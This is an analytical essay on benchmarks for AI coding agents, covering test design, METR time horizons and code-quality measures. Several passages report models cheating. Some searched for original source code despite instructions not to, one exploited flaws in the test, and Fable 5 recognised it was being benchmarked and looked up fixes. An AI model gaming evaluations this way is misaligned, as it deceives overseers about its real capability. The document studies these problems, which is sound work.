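In 98.1% of ProgramBench runs, the agent submitted its program before reaching a limit. This makes the spending gap a less obvious explanation, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back. They are right that a longer deadline alone wouldn't have changed much for an agent that had already stopped, but stopping early doesn't show that more work would have been useless.

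Agents may have stopped early because they weren't told how much was missing. Factory's *What it takes for coding agents to complete large software tasks* describes a test in which Droid, the coding agent the company sells, had to rebuild the command-line tool of GDAL, a widely used library for map data. The tool has about 600,000 lines of code behind it. As in ProgramBench, Droid could run the original without limit but had no tests. It wrote 17,000 lines that reproduced 36% of the tool's behaviour, then decided it was done, although it had time and money left. The code it had written was solid, and the common uses worked.

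Visible tests would have made that mistake hard to miss. They also make it more likely that a program passes every test. Suppose an agent's program has a 0.5% chance of failing each test, independently of the others. ProgramBench's median is 770 tests per program, so the chance of passing them all is 0.995^770, or about 2%. If the agent could see two-thirds of the tests and fix every failure among them, only about 260 would still be uncertain, and the chance would rise to 27%. The benefit would probably be larger, because a repair prompted by a visible test often fixes some hidden failures too.

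Yang and colleagues checked that no test used an option missing from the documentation, and an agent can run the original program to see what an option does, so the tasks are fair in that sense. But a program like FFmpeg accepts so many combinations of options and files that an agent can try only a tiny fraction of them. MirrorCode provides sample tests that show the agent which kinds of input matter, whereas in ProgramBench the agent has to guess.

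MirrorCode's figure of 17 programs also reflects the best of many runs, while each model had one attempt at each ProgramBench task. Yang and colleagues left the models on their default settings, although the first model to solve a task was GPT-5.5 set to high effort.

I would expect visible tests to matter most, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways to be sure.

 
Giving agents two-thirds of ProgramBench's tests, and changing nothing else, would settle it. A large improvement would support Greenblatt's view of easy-to-verify tasks.

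### What passing the tests proves

Suppose a rebuilt program gives the wrong output for a share *p* of all inputs. Its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.15% and *n* is 2,000, that chance is about 5%. So if a program passes all 2,000 random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.15% of inputs. This limit is approximately 3/*n*.

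The best versions of gotree failed one test out of 2,001, which raises the limit to about 0.24%. That is still too low, because the agent had used the visible tests to find and fix its mistakes, so passing them is weak evidence of how the program handles new inputs. If gotree has the average share of held-out tests, about 680 were hidden. Passing all 680 would put the limit at about 0.44%.

In the bakery example, three years of payslips for twelve staff provide 432 tests. If the new payroll program matches every one, the limit is about 0.7%. The bakery issues 144 payslips a year, so the program could match all the old payslips and still get about one wrong each year.

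The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use, which is never quite true. MirrorCode's tests come from the original programs' test suites, real data and language models. People who write test suites tend to look for awkward cases, so a program that passes may do better in everyday use than the limit implies. But tests for the same feature often pass or fail together, so 2,000 tests may provide less evidence than 2,000 independent ones would. Attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs is little evidence that a program is secure.

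ProgramBench's tests may not cover some of a program's behaviour. For a sample of 100 programs, they run about 80% of the original's lines on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. But they run under half of FFmpeg's lines, so an agent could pass every FFmpeg test without reproducing anything the rest of the code does.

Neither benchmark scores the new program's speed or memory use. Yang and colleagues note that a program could pass their tests while running orders of magnitude more slowly than the original. The tests also don't show whether the code would be easy to maintain.

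### Memory and cheating

Any benchmark built on well-known open-source programs risks contamination, and older benchmarks show clear signs of it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that models scored at most 53% on tasks from repositories outside a popular bug-fixing benchmark, noticeably worse than on tasks from repositories inside it. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the benchmark's material.

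Yang and colleagues tried to make copying harder by forbidding agents from using the original program's language. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did noticeably worse under this rule, all three GPT models did slightly better, and the others hardly changed. If the models had mostly been reproducing memorized code, all of them should have done worse. The test is limited, though, because models had already chosen a different language in half of the runs without the rule. A model can also reproduce a program's design from memory in a new language, as Lattner thinks Claude did with GCC and LLVM.

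MirrorCode's Ada tasks have the same limitation. Epoch AI keeps three of its 25 programs secret so that developers can't train later models on them, but this doesn't help if the original code was already public. Epoch AI's check for memorised code is still the best evidence against memorisation, and the researchers expect the results to carry over to programs the models have never seen. Having models rebuild programs written after their training ended would test this expectation much more directly.

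Agents can also look for the answer while they work. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, then had nine AI judges read the records. A majority of the judges flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly for looking up the source code, but in only 1% of GPT-5 mini's. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the first three models' tasks, so those models' exact rates are doubtful, but the rates were high enough that the researchers blocked internet access altogether. Epoch AI told agents to cheat on MirrorCode, and none succeeded.

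### How much of software work this represents

METR helped develop MirrorCode partly because its own collection of tasks had too few long ones. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone replying from METR's side called it unfortunate that the new tasks turned out "less representative" than hoped. They are less representative because programmers seldom have to reproduce an existing program down to the last character, with the original available to check every detail against.

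A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raised a different objection, that most of the target programs are collections of separate functions, each of which is easy to write and has many published examples. An agent could then finish a large program by doing a long series of small jobs. This describes gotree fairly well, since some of its commands probably have little to do with each other. It describes pkl much less well, because the parts of a programming language depend heavily on one another, and an error in how it handles variables could affect almost every program written in it.

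Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the important result is that agents can explore an unfamiliar program from the outside and learn enough to build their own version. He suggests that very capable agents might one day learn from the world in the same way, and even reproduce human industry by observing it.

Exploring the program takes skill. Like a scientist, the agent has to guess how something works and then choose an experiment that could prove the guess wrong. But the agent's experiments are very easy. Each one is quick, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, and the agent starts with a manual, whereas someone studying a factory or a living cell has none of these advantages.

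### Programs that keep growing

In MirrorCode the target never changes, so an agent can plan the whole program from the start. Two benchmarks from November 2026 are closer to ordinary software work because requests arrive one after another and the agent must build on its own earlier code.

The first benchmark comes from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had nine models build 17 web products modelled on widely used software, from 241 feature requests, about 14 per product. Each product was graded only once it was finished, by an agent that used it through a web browser, as a customer would, and followed a set of test plans. There were 544 plans in total, and a product counted as working only if it passed all of its own.

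The three best models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product has 32 plans on average. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would fully complete about 52% of its products (0.98^32). The real figure is somewhat higher, perhaps because failures tend to cluster in the same products.

Across three releases of one model family, the share of working products rose from 3% to 53% on the eight products that Replit has made public, and the cost of each build fell by more than half. Replit has good reason to want accurate scores because it uses the benchmark to choose which models to offer its customers.

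*Multi-step SWE* (Zihao Lin, 2026) reports much lower success on a harder set of tasks. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests, each involving several hours of work. An agent might have to build a component, then extend it, upgrade it and make it faster. Some chains start from nothing and others from an existing open-source program. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model.

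These results are consistent with Newman's argument that a project is more than a bundle of tasks, since a bad early decision can cause trouble many steps later. But ordinary failures at each step could also produce low scores. If all ten steps in a chain have to succeed, an agent that completes each step 84% of the time will finish about 18% of chains, even if no step makes the next one harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have agents attempt the later steps twice, once starting from their own code and once from a good version that someone else wrote. If Newman is right, the agents should do clearly better with the other person's code.

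## How long a task models can finish, measured in human working time

A score such as 17 programs out of 25 depends heavily on which programs the researchers chose. If they instead measure each task by how long it takes people, they can put a small bug fix and a month-long project on one scale and compare models released years apart. METR has published such measurements since March 2025. Many people now treat its graph as a summary of AI progress in general, though METR doesn't claim that much.

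### From attempts to hours

Kwa and colleagues, who developed the method at METR, began with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast.

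METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person raises less than they would raise an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Agents then attempt each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

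*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly a half.

Suppose an agent makes nine attempts at tasks of each of four lengths (these data are invented):

| Human time | Successes out of 9 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 1 to 2 |
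| 16 hours | 1 | 1 to 8 |

Each time the task gets four times as long, the odds fall by a factor of four, so *β* is 1. The agent's 50% horizon, where the odds are even, is two hours, which is halfway between one hour and four hours on a logarithmic scale. No task in the set was exactly two hours long. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in the real data, where 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

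The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can produce odd results. If the invented agent succeeded three times instead of once at the 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would rise to about three hours, but its 80% horizon would drop to about 23 minutes. The curve would have to flatten to fit the new results, even though the agent would do no worse at any task length. METR (2026) acknowledges the problem and thinks a more flexible curve would be better.

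METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can work by itself. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so someone who knows the project might need much less time.

A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

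### The update of November 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour, after doubling roughly every seven months. Growth then sped up. *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong about METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing budgets.

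No slowdown had appeared by 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is still a tenfold increase each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

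If that pace continued, language models would by around September 2027 be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues originally projected this for between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four reasonable statistical models that fit the January data equally well and give very different forecasts.

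Agents sometimes finish tasks much longer than their 50% horizon. This is one reason a 27-hour horizon is consistent with MirrorCode, where agents rebuilt programs that would take an engineer weeks. Epoch AI's range for the biology toolkit is 80 to 680 hours. With the slope from the invented example, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 25% of 80-hour tasks and 4% of 680-hour tasks.

That can't be the whole explanation, because agents rebuilt most of MirrorCode's programs at least once. The tasks also differ: METR's have clear instructions, but MirrorCode's are specified more exactly because the agent can run the original program. Cotra (2026), of METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents already seemed to have a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. MirrorCode's budgets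 are also unusually large. Its human times are guesses, so "weeks" may be too long.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included tasks whose answers a computer couldn't check, because anyone automating AI research would face similar ones. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, which involves choosing an ability worth measuring, thinking of a task that requires it, and foreseeing how a model might pass without having it. Often nobody can tell whether a design is good until someone builds the test and runs it.

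METR's researchers scored models' evaluation designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet METR also rated newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both judgments can be right if a design can be competent enough to clear the bar without being one that anyone at METR would want to build.

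In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had already listed a similar test, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, among its five tests of Opus 5.5. The standard in such a test presumably comes from human ratings, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with the raters even when it is right. The evaluation-design result has less of this weakness, because the people who found the designs useless were the people who would have used them.

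The gap can also appear within a single model's results. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

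Greenblatt's ranking of tasks by how easily someone can check them would predict that models do worse on the judgement tasks, though these may also be harder for other reasons. It will be difficult to measure how fast models are improving at them, because experts have to grade each attempt by hand and, without a clear pass mark, there is no success rate to plot on METR's curve. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects this to remain difficult. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

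### How precise the hours are

In early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Such wide intervals are common when a model solves most of the tasks in a set. If the invented agent had succeeded on all nine attempts at every length up to 16 hours, the data would fit a horizon of 100 hours and one of 1,000 hours equally well.

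METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

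Small decisions also matter more when few tasks remain unsolved. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

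The human times are uncertain as well. METR treats each as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without that assumption:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider.
- Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's average leaves them out, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.
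- If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical skilled people, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62.

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grew with the length of the task wouldn't cancel out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average tester, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

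So METR's numbers are much better evidence of how fast horizons are growing on its tasks than of what any horizon is.

### Tasks in a test and tasks at work

Critics of the graph mostly object that METR's tasks aren't realistic enough. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this case against people who share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. METR partly agrees, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially.

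METR defends the trend with evidence from messier tasks and from other fields. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the cleaner half. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed. The critic in Transformer replied that the measurements from other fields aren't independent evidence, because many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them.

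Data from real jobs would be a better test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own work. He also used an index of benchmark scores to work out the 80% horizon that METR's trend would imply for each company's models. The implied horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google.

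The size of that gap is less of a problem than it looks, because METR itself expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and because Naam compared the companies' data with an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement. His finding that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied is a bigger problem. If that continued, it would contradict the defence that models improve at the same rate on messy tasks as on clean ones, but four months at one company is too short a period to show that it will.

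One plausible reason for real work to lag is that recent progress has sped up mainly in fields where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning for this reason. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way.

### Whether capability has a scale

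A more basic objection would apply even if METR's tasks were perfectly realistic and its times exact. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI on which every step is the same size, as every degree Celsius is. Statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a big leap" require such a scale.

He compares benchmarks to school exams. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Chess results are just as hard to turn into a measure of skill. The best chess programs never lose to people, largely because they never make a clear mistake, yet few would call them infinitely better.

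How large an advance in time horizon seems depends on how we assume hours relate to capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. If capability rises in step with hours, the seven hours between them are a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If each doubling is an equal step, the two models are only 1.3 steps apart, compared with about 13 steps between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. We can't tell from the data which description is right. Lewis points out that a model's horizon grows roughly exponentially with its total score on METR's tasks, so steady gains in the score look explosive when plotted in hours.

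Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found evidence that doublings of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. The study used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human working time. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ord had already noted that models fail at some tasks that take people seconds, but can quickly do others that would take people a very long time.

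Horizons can be useful even if they don't measure capability on an even scale. Someone deciding what work to give an agent wants to know how often it will finish, and doesn't need to know whether it is twice as capable as last year's. Forecasting when models will reach a 167-hour horizon also requires only a steady trend in hours. Lewis's argument is stronger against people who conclude from an upward bend in the curve that intelligence is accelerating, or who treat a horizon on software tasks as a measure of general ability.

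### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a prediction of the best model's horizon at the end of the year, which she withdrew seven weeks later. The longest horizon METR had measured at the time was five hours. The long-run trend would have brought that to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought growth might have sped up, so her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

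Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally because the interval around it was so wide. But METR's set had 19 software tasks that its researchers thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably. Agents had also built a browser and a C compiler that were flawed but better than most people had expected. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that the time horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

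METR's figure of 27 hours in November is much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to the one that replaced it. But the tasks were new and harder, so the figure doesn't show that she should have kept the first forecast. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have grown to about 75 hours by 20 November, and even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval would have grown to 33 hours. So an hour of human work on the new tasks is probably harder for models than an hour on the old ones.

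Cotra also suspected that the measure would stop making sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But people can divide a month-long project, and they nearly always divide projects that take years. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, and Cotra wondered whether many large software projects are more like that collection of short tasks than they seem. If they are, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the rest.

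Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. This is close to Newman's view that a project is more than its parts. Cotra still expected agents to get surprisingly far, because they are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team would.

One of her colleagues suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it. If fifty engineers could divide up a rebuild and finish it in a week, it would count as a week's work, even though it would take about 2,000 hours in total. Newman's Scalyr would probably still count as years, because extra engineers couldn't have learned any sooner what its customers wanted.

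## Whether the code is good enough to keep and use

A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to maintain. If the bakery's payroll program has its overtime rule copied into nine places, it will pay everyone correctly until the rule changes and somebody updates only eight of them. Researchers have looked for problems like this by having experts, or models in place of experts, review agents' code. They have also studied what happens when people use AI to produce software at work.

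### What maintainers would accept

Open-source projects already have a procedure for judging new code. A programmer submits a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the shared code or sends it back.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early attempt to hold an agent to this standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes, including four that had passed every test, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. All four passing changes included too few tests, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original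 task took.

Four changes is a very small sample. If maintainers accepted half of all such changes, they would still reject all four about 6% of the time. METR's staff were also guessing what the maintainers would think.

METR fixed both problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those, so even experts often disagree about what is good enough. After METR allowed for this disagreement, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still have failed review. Some had only poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

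The repairs were small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions, so the study can't show much about large programs. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Scores on the automatic tests seemed to be rising faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but that difference mostly disappears if one counts only the models that were the best available at release.

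### Correctness and design scored separately

Maintainers' time is expensive, so newer benchmarks try to reproduce their judgement automatically. One is *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), which Snorkel AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, runs with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from recent work on 12 open-source projects, mostly by experienced contributors. The instructions resemble messages from a colleague. In one task, the agent has to find out why a database's backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system.

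Short instructions make grading harder because good solutions can differ in unforeseen ways. In one task, the agent has to add support for multi-step jobs to a testing tool. The original developer's version looks for a folder called "steps". A folder called "phases" would have worked just as well, but a test written in advance would fail it. The benchmark therefore uses a second agent, which reads the submitted code and follows a human expert's recipe to write tests that fit it. Before using a task, the researchers check that this process passes the expert's own solution three times out of three and never passes an empty one.

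A solution that passes these tests counts towards the model's basic solve rate. To count towards the "tasteful" rate, it must also avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare tolerably with the expert's version. Language models judge these qualities against a low standard, which Snorkel AI compares to requiring a grade better than a D.

Ehrenberg (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that, in July 2026, Fable 5 produced working code on 46.5% of tasks (its basic rate) and cleared the design checks on 29.1% (its tasteful rate). GPT-5.5 produced working code more often, on 56.8% of tasks, but cleared the design checks on only 15.9%.

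Three weeks later Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, published new scores using three attempts per task, a slightly different set of tasks and two judges instead of one. Fable 5's tasteful rate rose to 34.7%. GPT-5.5's nearly doubled, to 29.5%, although its basic rate fell. Because several things changed at once, the change in judges may not explain the increase, and the model may also have run at a different effort setting. Still, small differences in a design score mean little if the score can move that far for the same model.

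The current leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses the new grading. The last column below divides the second score by the first.

| Model | Basic rate | Tasteful rate | Share of working solutions that passed on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Fable 5 | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
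| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

Opus 4.8 was much better than Opus 4.7 at design and slightly worse at getting code to work. Since then, models have improved mainly by producing working code more often. About a third of the working code still fails a lenient check on its design.

In July, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced 33 tasteful solutions on 95 tasks. All three succeeded on only 13 tasks, but at least one succeeded on 55. A team that ran all three and could reliably pick out the good solution would have succeeded 58% of the time, well above the best single model today. But picking out the good solution takes the same judgement that the models often lack when they write the code.

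The judges grade by comparing a design with the expert's, so they can miss one that is better but very different. They are also language models, so they may favour habits that other models share. Cheating is also a problem. Fable 5 showed signs of recognising that it was taking a benchmark in 49% of the runs Ehrenberg's team analysed, and in those runs it often searched for the original fix. Snorkel AI has since restricted internet access and leaves out tasks where a leading model cheated successfully.

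### Agents that inherit their own code

In Senior SWE-bench, the agent starts from code that skilled people have kept in order, but an agent that builds a large program alone has to extend its own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programs, each of which grows through three to eight rounds of new requirements. In one, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. It must then add support for two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for three further languages. An agent that assumed in the first round that every file would be Python must rewrite much of its code.

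The agent never sees the tests, and each round starts with a fresh session that has only the existing code and the new requirements. Besides running hidden tests, the researchers measure how the code changes. One of their measures, erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function *f* gets a mass of

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with every "if", and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

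For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 200, and ten small functions with a mass of 20 each. The program's erosion is 50%. If an agent adds the next feature by putting more branches in the big function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, that function's mass rises to 360 and the program's erosion to 64%. Putting the feature in a new small function would have lowered erosion.

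Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In a program for managing computing resources, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing almost identical branches for seven options. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. The agents' code averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 human projects.

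Orlanski and colleagues also found that the agents' code got worse several times as fast per step as the code in the human projects. That comparison is less convincing because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small, new program, whereas a human step is the change between randomly chosen points in a project's history. Those points may be far apart, and the software is often mature.

Some of the bad style is a default that instructions can change. Giving GPT-5.5 a list of habits to avoid cut its erosion from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But the share of rounds in which it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and such instructions did little to slow the decay as the programs grew.

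No model in the paper finished any program with every test passing. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of rounds. GPT-6 Astra leads the current leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* with 16.3%. Astra's verbosity is down to 16%, lower than the human average, but its erosion is still 56%.

The 16.3% score makes the agents look worse than they are. The code in each round also has to pass the tests from earlier rounds, so one case missed in the second round can make every later round fail. If only the new tests count, Astra's score nearly doubles, to 31.6%, and Opus 5.5 passes the tests of each round's main functions 74% of the time. As in ProgramBench, the agents have to guess which unusual cases the hidden tests cover.

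Orlanski leads the benchmark at Wisconsin, with some funding from Snorkel AI, and also contributed to Senior SWE-bench, so the two benchmarks aren't entirely independent. Orlanski's benchmark measures quality with fixed rules, which avoids the biases of a model judge. But fixed rules don't measure whether the parts of a program are sensible, and a program with short, tidy functions could still be organised around the wrong idea.

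### Standards written by maintainers

Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. The maintainer lists "blockers", which are requirements a change must meet to be merged, and less important criteria with different weights. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets.

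In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass both versions. But if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each.

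Opus 4.8 led in June with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Four other models trail Opus 5.5 by 17 to 22 points on the new version, up from 5 to 8 on the old one. Either the new tasks separate models better, or some developers had fitted their models to tasks like the old ones.

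These percentages are average marks, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. Programs and language models apply the criteria. No maintainer reads the changes during scoring, and one who did might object to something the criteria don't cover. Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination, which also makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists scores for the previous version, but takes them from Cognition.

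### Programmers who use AI

In all three benchmarks, the agent works alone. At most companies, a programmer would read the agent's work, ask for fixes and submit the improved version. Evidence about that arrangement shows how useful agents are to the people steering them, but not what agents can do by themselves. For example, an agent that needs a ten-second correction every hour could double a programmer's output and still fail every test that requires it to work alone.

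METR took its 18 tasks from a 2025 trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced open-source developers down. Results from 2026 are much more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

That is good evidence that the extra code wasn't obviously broken. It is weaker evidence that the developers got twice as much done, because people told to double their output can partly do so by splitting the same work into smaller changes. Reversals also reveal only some kinds of bad code. The payroll program with nine copies of the overtime rule would cause no trouble until the rule changed, and even then someone would probably fix it without reversing the original work.

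Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

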